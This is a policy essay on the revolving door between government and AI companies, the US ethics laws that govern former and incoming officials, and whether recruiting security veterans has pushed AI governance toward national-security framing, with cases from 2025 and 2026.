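Higher pay is the obvious reason for officials to leave government, but the difference is hard to measure. Companies aren't bound by the federal salary cap and can offer shares, which nonprofits can't. MuckRock's *The Obama-Biden Revolving Door* examined 77 people who served under Obama, left during Trump's first term and returned under Biden. Their assets rose by a median of 270 percent. This shows that leaving government can be lucrative, but it doesn't measure what AI companies pay. The figure covers many industries and years when share prices rose, and MuckRock chose people who had left government and returned.

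When an AI company hires a former official, the government doesn't always lose someone it would otherwise have kept. Biden's political appointees had to leave when Trump took office, so OpenAI didn't hire most of them away from government jobs. Driscoll resigned after reported clashes with the defence secretary. The directors of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and its parent agency both left in early 2025, as the administration planned job cuts, and one of them went to a standards organisation, according to Fortune (2025).

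Officials were also leaving the White House in 2026. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that David Sacks had moved to an outside advisory council, his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June, and Thomas Lind, the national cyber director's head of policy, was leaving too.

Some appointments take expertise away from government. Christiano still advises the Commerce Department, but he will stay out of its work on OpenAI, including tests of OpenAI's models, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). This is the right way to avoid a conflict of interest, but it means the government can't use one of its most experienced testers on one of the most important developers. In Britain, Matt Clifford gave up the chair of the government's advanced research agency in the same week and joined Anthropic.

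Nonprofits probably lose more from these moves than the figures show, because many of the people who left government in 2025 could have joined them instead. A think tank that wanted Mulligan would have had to compete with OpenAI on pay and access to unreleased models. Part-time posts do less damage because think tanks still have the person's time. Fontaine became a trustee while running a think tank, and Baker kept three outside affiliations, though the think tanks may find it harder to criticise Anthropic without someone asking about the connection.

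### Collin Burns and the way into government

People also move from the technology industry into government. Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, directs the Office of Personnel Management, according to Common Dreams. That office runs US Tech Force and is responsible for setting up the reserve of AI experts, so he has considerable influence over which technologists the government recruits.

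Collin Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic when the Commerce Department chose him in April 2026 to direct its AI testing centre. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). MeriTalk, citing the same report, adds that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

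The Commerce Department gave a milder account. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided "to move in a different direction". *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, in the department's version, it picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Both accounts can be true, because new staff often do their paperwork in the first week. But only unnamed sources gave the reason, and the department didn't confirm it.

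The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. Axios reported in July that he had resigned after three months. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Department that the centre could not be without a leader while Chinese models were advancing so rapidly. Burns might not have stayed longer than Fall, but he knew from the inside how two leading developers worked, and the centre's job was to test their models.

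The administration had appointed Kupor and others with industry experience, so that experience alone can't explain the decision. Links to Anthropic didn't always rule someone out either. Christiano belonged to Anthropic's oversight body until he joined the testing centre in 2024, and he worked at the centre under both Biden and Trump. But his post was technical, while Burns was going to run the centre. A researcher who joins a company to learn about frontier AI can't know which government will be hiring when they want to leave, or what it will think of their employer.

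## What the law lets former officials do

An American official can usually start work at an AI company the day after leaving government, even if they dealt with that company in office. Federal law mostly restricts what they do in the new job, especially whom they contact on the company's behalf. It limits their involvement in individual deals much more effectively than their influence over policy.

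### Contacting former colleagues

Most of the limits on former officials are in section 207 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*. Breaking them is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, or up to five if the violation is wilful.

| Who | What they may not do | How long | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All executive branch staff | Try to influence any federal agency or court, for someone else, about a specific case they worked on | Permanently | Private advice, new cases, general policy |
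| All executive branch staff | The same, for a specific case that was under their responsibility in their last year | Two years | Private advice, new cases, general policy |
| Staff who worked on a trade or treaty negotiation | Use restricted information to help anyone with that negotiation | One year | Agreements that don't need the Senate's consent |
| Senior staff | Try to influence their old agency, for someone else, on any matter | One year | Private advice, other agencies, Congress |
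| Cabinet members and the highest White House staff | Try to influence their old agency, or top appointees anywhere in the executive branch | Two years | Private advice, Congress |
| Senior staff and above | Represent or advise a foreign government or party that wants to influence US officials | One year | Foreign companies |

A "specific case" is one with identifiable parties, such as a contract, an application or a lawsuit. An agreement to test one company's models would qualify, but the voluntary framework for all frontier developers probably wouldn't, because it is general policy. A mid-ranking official who spent a year designing that framework could therefore lobby the government about it for a developer the day after leaving government.

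All these limits except those on negotiations and foreign governments apply only to contacts with officials. *Hiring From the Federal Government*, a law-firm guide, notes that strictly "behind the scenes" communications are permitted. A former official can choose the arguments, draft the letter and suggest whom to call, as long as a colleague makes the contact and doesn't present the message as coming from the former official.

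Cooling-off periods, which bar former officials from contacting their old agency for a fixed time, apply only to senior officials. A civilian counts as senior if their pay, excluding any supplement for living in an expensive city, is at least 86.5 percent of the second-highest rate on the pay scale for top appointees. That threshold is a little under $200,000. Generals and admirals also count as senior. Most AI specialists in ordinary civil service posts earn less than the threshold, so they have no cooling-off period.

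The one-year ban on contacting a former senior official's old agency can also cover only part of a department. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Part 2641* lists the parts of departments that count as separate agencies for the ban. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a former vice chief of naval operations may not contact the secretary of the Navy but may contact the secretary of defense. NIST and the export-control bureau count as separate agencies within Commerce, and NIST gained this status when the Office of Government Ethics (2008) granted the department's request. The list does not narrow the ban for officials on the top appointees' pay scale, so a former Army secretary such as Dan Driscoll could not lobby any part of the Defense Department for a year.

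Some exceptions help researchers. The cooling-off periods don't apply to employees of an accredited university who speak on its behalf, so a former assistant secretary could lobby their old department for Georgetown's CSET but not for an independent think tank. Former officials may also testify under oath and supply purely technical information under procedures the agency accepts. The technical exception would let an engineer explain how a model works but not argue over the terms of access. Another exception covers statements based on special knowledge, but only if nobody is paying for them, so a salaried analyst probably couldn't rely on it.

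Congressional staff who earn at least three-quarters of a member's salary face a separate one-year lobbying ban after they leave. A former Senate aide may not lobby anyone in the Senate, while a former aide to a House member is barred only from lobbying that member and the member's staff. The Senate rule covers people on the Senate's payroll, so as worded it does not cover a fellow paid by a nonprofit, though the Senate's ethics rules may still apply.

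### Contractors, the Pentagon and foreign governments

Officials who buy for the government face limits beyond those on lobbying, as the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012) explains. Under the Procurement Integrity Act, an official who held certain roles in a contract worth more than $10 million may not accept pay from the contractor for a year. The roles include choosing the winner, leading the technical evaluation and managing the programme. An officer who selected an AI company for a $50 million contract couldn't join it during that year, even as a consultant, but could immediately join a competitor or a division of the company that makes unrelated products. The ban doesn't cover an official who only wrote the strategy that made the purchase necessary.

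Section 1045 of the 2018 defence act bars three- and four-star generals and admirals, and civilians of similar rank, from lobbying on Pentagon matters for two years after they leave. For one- and two-star officers, and civilians of similar rank, the ban lasts one year. Lobbying here includes research and preparation, so a retired general at an AI company couldn't write the talking points for a colleague's meeting with the deputy secretary of defense. The general could still lobby Congress for a bigger AI budget or help engineers adapt the company's product for soldiers. Section 1045 also doesn't cover contacts with mid-ranking officers, though section 207 may still forbid them.

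A separate rule covers intelligence officers who held posts that their agency designated as sensitive. For 30 months, they may not do national security or intelligence work for a foreign government or a company it controls. The ban is permanent for China, Russia and a few other countries. A former NSA analyst might need a waiver to join the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, but not to join GovAI, a nonprofit. Retired military officers need official approval before they take pay from any foreign government, because the Constitution forbids them to accept it without Congress's consent.

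### Secrets and clients

People with access to the most sensitive intelligence generally sign a lifelong agreement to submit relevant writing for government review before publishing it. Reviewers can remove classified information but aren't supposed to censor opinions. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he hadn't submitted for review, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information.

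For a think tank, the delay in review may matter more than what reviewers delete. The standard agreement gives them 30 working days, or about six weeks. A former intelligence analyst who had to submit an article like EPIC's prompt criticism of NSPM-11 for review might have got it back after the discussion was over.

Lawyers also have to follow the rules of their profession. Under the American Bar Association's model rule, which most states have adopted in some form, a former government lawyer may not work for a private client on a specific matter they handled in office, even by giving advice in private, unless the agency consents in writing. The lawyer's new firm can take the work if it keeps the lawyer off the matter, gives them no share of the fee and notifies the agency. In Washington, D.C., the agency can't waive the ban on the lawyer.

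*After Leaving Government*, a list of federal ethics rules, includes another limit that matters mainly to former officials who join partnerships. They may not share in profits the firm earned by dealing with the government while they were still officials.

### Job offers while still in office

Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* quotes former lobbyist Jack Abramoff as saying that once he had suggested to congressional staff that they might work for him, "that was it, we own them".

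Section 208 of the same title guards against this in the executive branch by making it a crime for officials to work on a matter that affects a company they are negotiating with for a job. Ethics regulations apply earlier, once an official sends a company a CV or answers its approach with anything other than a refusal. Saying "Let's talk after we sign the agreement" doesn't count as a refusal. If the company ignores an unsolicited CV, the official may resume work on matters that affect it after two months. Officials senior enough to file public financial disclosures must also notify their ethics office within three business days of starting negotiations.

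An official who only hopes for a job offer, and has told nobody, has no duty to do anything. But someone on a small AI testing team who applied to every leading developer could lawfully do almost none of their job.

### Arriving from an AI company

Section 208 also applies to people who join the government from outside. It bars officials from taking part in a matter that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child or an outside organisation where they are an employee or director. Paul Christiano's withdrawal from Commerce's work on OpenAI fits this rule.

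This rule covers more policy work than the limits on departing officials do, because it applies to decisions about a small, identifiable group of companies as well as to specific cases. Since only a handful of firms develop frontier models, a newcomer who still owned shares in one of them would probably have to stay out of all work on the voluntary framework, even though a departing official could lobby about it the day after leaving.

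Officials whose shares create a conflict of interest have several options. They can withdraw from the affected work, but that makes little sense if their whole job is frontier AI. They can sell the shares, and a certificate from the Office of Government Ethics lets many officials postpone the tax on the gain, though shares in a private company may be hard to sell. Small holdings of publicly traded shares are exempt, and the limit has long been $15,000 when the matter involves the company itself. The official who appointed them can also issue a waiver after deciding that the financial interest is too small to affect their work.

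Even after selling all their holdings, newcomers normally have to spend a year avoiding cases in which a recent employer is a party, unless the agency decides that it needs them. The period is two years if the employer gave them a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning they were joining the government. A developer that let a departing researcher keep unvested shares could therefore make the researcher less useful to the agency.

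Special government employees work for the government no more than 130 days a year and can keep an outside job. This arrangement suits experts from companies, but section 208 still applies to them, as it does to people on IPA loans. Even in an emergency, an engineer on leave from a developer would need a waiver to investigate that developer's model. A special government employee who serves fewer than 60 days in their final year avoids the one-year cooling-off period.

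Public Citizen's *How Industry Insiders Are Running the Department of Commerce* finds that more than one in four of Trump's senior appointees there have apparent conflicts of interest. An apparent conflict isn't necessarily a violation, since the official may have sold the asset or withdrawn from the affected work.

### The missing ethics pledge

Presidents have often added stricter rules by making appointees sign a pledge. The Congressional Research Service's *Ethics Pledges and Other Executive Branch Employee Restrictions* compares the Clinton, Obama, Trump and Biden pledges. In his first term, Trump barred appointees from lobbying their old agencies for five years. According to the National Law Review, that ban included background preparation and strategy work, so it also covered private advice in support of lobbying.

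No ethics pledge appears to be in force in December 2026. Trump revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025 (State and Federal Communications, *Biden’s Ethics Executive Order for Appointees Revoked*, 2025) and did not replace it. In early 2026, the White House did not tell PolitiFact whether it planned new limits on former officials' jobs. *Former Trump Officials Are Lobbying the Agencies They Just Left* (Shaw, 2026) found that there was still no pledge in late July, and no later order seems to have changed this.

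Biden's pledge barred appointees from lobbying their old agencies for two years after they left. If it had stayed in force, appointees who left with him in January 2025, including those who now work for AI companies, could not have lobbied those agencies until January 2027.

Shaw found several officials in lobbying disclosures for the second quarter of 2026 who had moved quickly into lobbying. A White House deputy press secretary who left in August 2025 was lobbying the White House and the Commerce Department, and his clients included a chipmaker and a quantum computing company. Shaw says such moves are legal because there is no pledge. But section 207 applies with or without a pledge, so whether each contact is legal also depends on the person's former pay and which office they approached.

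### A Commerce official with three offers

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre is part of NIST. In May 2026 the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

Suppose a senior manager at the centre negotiated the agreement with company A. In the manager's final year, someone they supervised handled a similar agreement with a rival, company B. The manager isn't a lawyer, had no part in buying anything from either company and earned enough to be subject to a one-year cooling-off period. Company A, company B and an independent think tank all offer them a job.

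| What the former manager wants to do | Day one | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advise A privately on its agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speak for A to officials about that agreement | No | No | No |
| Speak for A to the testing centre about something new | No | Yes | Yes |
| Speak for A to the export-control bureau about something new | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advise B privately on its agreement | Yes, without using A's secrets | Yes, without using A's secrets | Yes, without using A's secrets |
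| Speak for B to officials about B's agreement | No | No | Yes |
| Lobby the centre on general testing policy for the think tank | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publish articles or brief Congress on testing policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At company A, the manager could help the company get out of the terms that the manager had negotiated for the government. The manager knows which tests the centre cares about most and which demands it would drop under pressure. They are not allowed to reveal classified information, but much of this knowledge is just a sense of how their former colleagues think. Someone else at A could use it in a meeting with the centre without the manager being there.

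The permanent ban lasts as long as the agreement does, so it matters when one agreement ends and another begins. Ethics regulations generally treat an amendment or extension as part of the same case, and a separate later contract as a new one. This question could easily come up with the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements. Someone who negotiated the 2024 versions would want an ethics office's opinion before discussing the renegotiated ones on behalf of either company.

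Company A might be more worried if the manager joined company B, because the centre may have learned during testing where A's unreleased model fails. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information, but its wording covers only people still in office. After the manager left, A would have to rely mainly on trade-secret lawsuits and any confidentiality agreement the manager had signed. The permanent ban would also cover B's agreement if the manager had worked on it personally, which is quite likely on a small team.

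The think tank would probably make the least use of the manager's inside knowledge against the government, yet the manager would face the same cooling-off period there as a company lobbyist. They could publish a detailed plan for better testing on day one but couldn't press the centre to adopt it for a year. If they worked for a university, they could press the centre on the university's behalf immediately.

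If the negotiator in the example had been paid less, they could lobby the centre on new matters from the first day. If they were a lawyer, they would generally need Commerce's consent even to give company A private advice on the agreement, and couldn't give it at all under the Washington bar's rule.

### Enforcement and its effects

Campaign Legal Center's *The Documented Decline of Ethics and Accountability in Federal Agencies* analysed the ethics office's 2025 survey of more than 140 agencies and other offices. Agencies had 274 fewer full-time ethics officials and issued 249 waivers of criminal ethics rules, nearly double the number in earlier years. The Justice Department declined to prosecute 94 percent of the violations that other agencies referred to it.

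The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the figures come from the agencies. They are still hard to interpret, because prosecutors turn down many referrals for weak evidence and the 94 percent covers other ethics offences besides breaches by former officials. Waivers are lawful, and an administration that recruits many people from industry will need more of them. The loss of ethics staff is more clearly a problem for honest recruits, who depend on them to explain what the rules allow.

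The director of the Office of Government Ethics can waive the one-year ban for certain senior positions and decides which parts of departments count as separate agencies. In June 2026, Trump chose Michael Chamberlain for the job (Bogardus, 2026, *Trump picks conservative watchdog to head ethics office*). Chamberlain had founded a group that often accused Biden's appointees of ethical lapses.

A pledge also needs enforcement. Holman, an ethics campaigner, told The Hill in *Trump axes Biden-era ethics order, lobbying restrictions* that nobody enforced Trump's first-term pledge. Trump released everyone from it on his last day in office, so the five-year pledge lasted at most four years.

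There is little direct evidence on whether cooling-off periods change behaviour. In 2007 Congress extended the lobbying ban on former senior Senate aides from their old office to the entire Senate. Cain and Drutman (2014), in *Congressional Staff and the Revolving Door*, found that the 2007 law modestly reduced the rate at which senior aides became lobbyists. But they counted only registered lobbyists, and some former aides may have done similar work without registering.

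*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that patent examiners, who also work for the Commerce Department, granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. A ban on contacting the patent office after leaving wouldn't prevent this, because examiners grant the patents before they leave. If officials favour AI companies in the same way, the rules on seeking jobs while in office matter more than the cooling-off period. Those rules are also harder to enforce, because they depend on officials reporting themselves.

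Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* looked at 27 people who had led AI work at federal agencies and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. The study didn't test the ethics rules, but it suggests that many AI officials will return to familiar employers, so a ban on working for those employers would burden these officials.

### Whether stricter rules would keep good people out

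Critics from both parties want tighter rules. Trump promised in his 2023 campaign to stop federal employees from taking jobs at companies they had regulated, but PolitiFact rates that promise as stalled. Campaign Legal Center wants an independent body to enforce the law. In the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog groups press Trump to reimpose ethics executive order*, Aaron Scherb of Common Cause asked why Trump, in his second term, would reject a pledge much like the one he imposed in his first.

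The usual objection to strict rules is that they drive away capable people. Congress addressed this concern by letting the ethics office waive the one-year ban where it would cause "undue hardship" in hiring. Obama's 2009 pledge barred recent lobbyists from working on the issues or in the agencies they had lobbied, with no exception for those who had lobbied for charities. Tom Malinowski, a lobbyist for Human Rights Watch, reportedly lost a chance at a human rights post because of it. A similar rule today could exclude former lobbyists for AI safety nonprofits as readily as former lobbyists for OpenAI.

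How much a rule deters people depends on what it forbids. A ban on contacting officials barely affects an engineer, because engineers rarely lobby, but it can remove most of a former Senate aide's value to a company. A two-year ban on working for any AI developer would affect the engineer more. The aide could lobby for another industry, but the engineer would miss working on several generations of models and might never join the testing centre.

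The most obvious gap is that former officials can give private advice on cases they handled for the government. Closing it would have barred the Commerce manager from working on one subject at company A but left the rest of the job open. Lawyers have accepted roughly that limit for decades and still compete for government posts. Closing the gap would not restrict lobbying on general policy, which probably matters more for AI risk. A future pledge could restrict that lobbying by copying Trump's first-term ban on lobbying and preparing to lobby, perhaps for two years rather than five. But appointees would have little reason to fear the ban unless somebody enforced it.

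## Whether recruiting security veterans turns AI governance into a security matter

A common worry about recruiting from the security world is that people trained to look for enemies will treat every question about AI as a question about defeating them. Governments increasingly treated frontier AI as a security matter in 2025 and 2026, and some of their actions were secret and abrupt. But there is little sign that recruits to AI governance organisations caused the known decisions, which came from political leaders and government agencies, often soon after a jump in what AI models could do.

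### What securitization means

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Securitization starts when a speaker with enough standing declares that something valuable, usually the nation, faces a threat to its existence. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can take exceptional measures, such as acting in secret or bypassing the usual procedures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, stress that success shows only that the claim was persuasive, not that the danger is real.

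A retired general who tells Congress that an AI model could destroy the power grid has taken the first step toward securitizing AI. Securitization follows only if the listeners agree and then accept a measure they would normally reject, such as letting officials block a model without publishing a reason. A think tank that only calls AI "a national security issue" falls far short of securitizing it.

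Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also distinguish security talk about threats from security talk about risks, and both from ordinary politics. The last row of this table adds an invented example, a model that could help someone design a pathogen.

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main concern | An enemy who could do direct harm | Conditions that could lead to harm | Costs and benefits |
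| Usual response | Secrecy and emergency action | Precautions and safety margins | Compromise with other goals |
| Pathogen example | Cut off all foreign users overnight | Require tests and safeguards before every release | Weigh misuse against the benefits for drug research |

### How recruits could make a difference

Security veterans could push AI governance towards the first column in several ways:

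- They may bring their vocabulary, so that a paper about unreliable models becomes a paper about adversaries.
- They may choose problems they already know how to work on, such as stolen model weights, over unfair decisions about welfare benefits.
- They may be comfortable with secrecy and classify results that outsiders need.
- They may take proposals to agencies where they have friends, so that an intelligence agency gets a task a civilian office could have done.
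- They may leave people out, because a meeting that requires a clearance excludes most academics, foreign researchers and civil rights groups.

The best evidence on vocabulary comes from Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who coded 25 American texts by theme. They counted 696 references to China in a report by the National Security Commission on AI, the temporary body that brought many defence professionals into AI policy. Militarization accounted for 10.7 percent of the coded passages in that report and regulation for 3.3 percent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization accounted for 1.6 percent and regulation for 20.3 percent.

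Congress had told the commission to study national security, which may explain this result better than the defence backgrounds of the people in charge. A Congressional Research Service report on the same subject scored 43.7 percent for militarization, four times the commission's score. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mostly attribute the differences to each institution's mandate. They also suspect that the party in power matters, but consider their evidence on that inconclusive. Coding one organisation's publications before and after it hired security veterans would be a better test.

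### The case for a security approach

Security institutions have money, legal powers and long experience of keeping secrets from capable adversaries. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to probe the best models for dangerous abilities. That is probably an overstatement, since Horizon points out that the Energy Department's national laboratories have a large scientific workforce and have evaluated models before. Still, few civilian offices could compete with the NSA or the laboratories.

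Security rules can also take effect sooner. ORF Middle East's *AI Safety on the Chopping Block* says that safety frameworks can take years of consultation, as the EU's AI Act did, while governments can already enforce cybersecurity and data protection rules. For someone who expects the most important decisions before 2029, this is a strong argument.

A measure that one country takes for selfish reasons may protect others too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example that if the United States made AI companies guard their model weights against China, terrorists would also find the weights harder to get. They also point out that states first gave up their biological weapons programmes because of their own security calculations and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. Arms-control veterans know how to turn such national decisions into international agreements. But this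 works only when governments fear the same thing, such as an engineered pathogen that threatens both the United States and China. Because a military lead for one is a loss for the other, the approach does not work for military competition between them.

Security language does not always lead to emergency measures. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) uses it to argue for mandatory government oversight of incidents involving AI models already in public use. The proposal draws on the rules for civilian nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research. Airlines, for example, already follow such rules as part of their normal operations.

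### The case against

Talk of a race with China can defeat regulation before anyone discusses the details. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they create a "nearly irresistible argument" against meaningful rules, because a choice among reasonable policies starts to look like a choice about survival. The paper finds the same framing in AI companies' submissions to the Trump administration. Amazon, for instance, wrote that open markets and "technological dynamism" best served national security. Companies can make this argument without security veterans, so excluding veterans from AI governance wouldn't get rid of it.

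In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object that people are using a supposed arms race to justify dropping well-tested ways of assessing risk. Engineers developed those methods for nuclear systems during the Cold War, when the United States really was in an arms race. This history also weakens the case against recruiting veterans, because it shows that a country can compete with a dangerous rival and still set strict limits on accidents. Someone who spent a career enforcing such limits on reactors or missiles might be the first to notice that an AI supplier hasn't met them.

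Khlaaf and Myers West also want democratic deliberation about how much harm is acceptable, which secrecy makes difficult. When a model passes an intelligence agency's classified test, the public can't tell whether the model is safe or the test was weak. A developer whose model fails may not learn enough to fix it.

Security offices also have little reason to care about some of the harm AI does. If a hiring model rejects disabled applicants, no foreign enemy is involved, so counter-intelligence officers won't investigate. The people who work on such problems need staff and attention from ministers, and both are limited.

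Capture by the military is a slower danger. An organisation that relies on the Pentagon for access, or hopes its staff will get jobs there, may hesitate to say that the Pentagon shouldn't buy a particular system, even if nobody orders it to keep quiet.

### Two institutes with new names

On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) says that safety means preventing harm in general, including harm from faulty technology, while security usually implies an attacker. The advocacy group warned that the new name might reflect a dangerously narrower focus, but noted that Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both ideas.

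The UK AI Safety Institute's remit did narrow somewhat. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and would work with partners including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess frontier AI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) interpreted the defence partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI in the military and security services.

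Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of the department were dealing with bias. He also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them. Loss of control therefore remained within the institute's remit, although the institute's name describes that risk poorly.

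Kyle attributed the change to 18 months of rising AI capabilities relevant to national security and to public expectations of such a body. Politics probably mattered too. The announcement came days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the joint pledge at an AI summit in Paris, and it presented security as a way to build the public confidence needed for economic growth. An elected minister made the decision, and neither the announcement nor the letter credits it to security professionals who had joined the institute. They may have advised Kyle privately, but rising capabilities and politics would be enough to explain the new name.

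On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) says he acted under President Trump's direction. The change is almost the reverse of securitization, since Lutnick complained that officials had imposed censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security".

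Yet the centre's new tasks were largely about security. It would look for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", compare American AI with that of adversaries, and search foreign systems for back doors. It would also resist foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. Carvao (2025) saw the renaming as a shift from public accountability and long-term risk to speed and competitiveness.

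Other governments were making similar choices. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found that the G7's statement on AI, issued in Canada that summer, didn't contain the word "safety". A shift among seven governments is hard to attribute to hiring by a few American and British organisations.

A year later, a draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026), dated 16 June, would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in the same civilian agency, replacing "Standards" with "Security". The draft came about ten weeks after the Mythos announcement, which suggests that the model's hacking abilities influenced the new wording more than any change of personnel did.

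### The export-control letter

The June 2026 order against Anthropic fits the theory much better than a new name does. On 12 June, Lutnick sent the company a letter barring all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans. It did so late the same day, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

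The government did not publish the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Anthropic said it cited "national security authorities". The government took a commercial product off the market within hours, on grounds that outsiders couldn't read. No AI safety law in the United States has ever worked so fast. People who think the models were dangerous will welcome that speed, but a secretary who simply disliked the company could act just as quickly.

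It is unclear who proposed the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Career officials from the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies could normally have used a review to object or ask for changes. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 that month, which would be odd if the agency had asked for the order. The known decision-maker was a political appointee who had spent his career in finance.

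Specialists played a more visible part in ending the restrictions. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that when Lutnick withdrew them, he cited an evaluation by Kessler's bureau of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands.

### The supply-chain designation

The government's other action against Anthropic had begun in March. Defense One reports that the company's executives had refused to let the government use its tools for mass surveillance of US citizens or to guide fully autonomous weapons. The administration then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out its products over six months.

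Critics of military capture have a strong example in this dispute, in which the government used a security power against a company for setting limits on military use. But the dispute was about the terms on which the Pentagon could use models it already had, and wasn't prompted by a new AI capability. Recruits are also an unlikely cause. Anthropic had set up an advisory council of former security officials seven months earlier and still refused the Pentagon's terms. James Baker, who had run the Pentagon's long-range research office, joined the company after the designation, when doing so was unlikely to please his former employer.

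Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both decisions in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

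The majority's reasoning could matter well beyond this dispute. A developer needs to be able to change a model to repair a dangerous fault, so if that ability counts as a threat, it can be both a safety measure and a security risk. On the other hand, exceptional measures are supposed to escape ordinary limits, and this one has been challenged in court and has lost once so far.

### The NSA and code-breaking research

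AI capabilities clearly came first in the cryptography case. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat and didn't affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

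In response, the NSA asked for a halt to AI-powered research on cryptography, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused theirs, according to unnamed sources in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic had held back since October and Google since November. A day earlier, VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had agreed. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

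The agency is considering going further by requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry and demanding to see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. Governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and the United States tried and failed to control strong encryption in the 1990s.

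There is good reason for restraint here, because a published method for breaking common encryption would help thieves before banks could replace their systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. But cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, as the companies acknowledge in their joint statement, and a clearance requirement would leave fewer people trying. The NSA also breaks codes, so if it saw the work first, it would learn of weaknesses it might prefer to exploit before anyone fixed them.

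VandeHei reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more closely than the public knew and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how the government and the companies handled encryption. If he is right, the United States has stricter oversight of frontier AI than Trump's voluntary framework suggests, and outsiders cannot judge whether officials held back the right models.

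Former officials working at the companies may have helped the warnings reach the right people. A board member like Paul Nakasone, who used to run the NSA, would know which officials to contact. But there is no public account of this happening, and any company that discovered it might be able to break internet encryption would probably have told the government anyway.

### Veterans who argue for restraint

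Security professionals don't all want the same policy. The former Pentagon official Mark Beall, for example, wants a treaty with China. Baker told Defense One that AI's strain on institutions was a decades-long problem that reached far beyond the armed forces. He ran the Pentagon office most likely to consider slow and unfamiliar dangers, which had been studying the consequences of robotics and AI since at least 2016. In 2025 the administration's political leaders closed it to concentrate on "pressing" challenges, then restored a smaller version seven months later.

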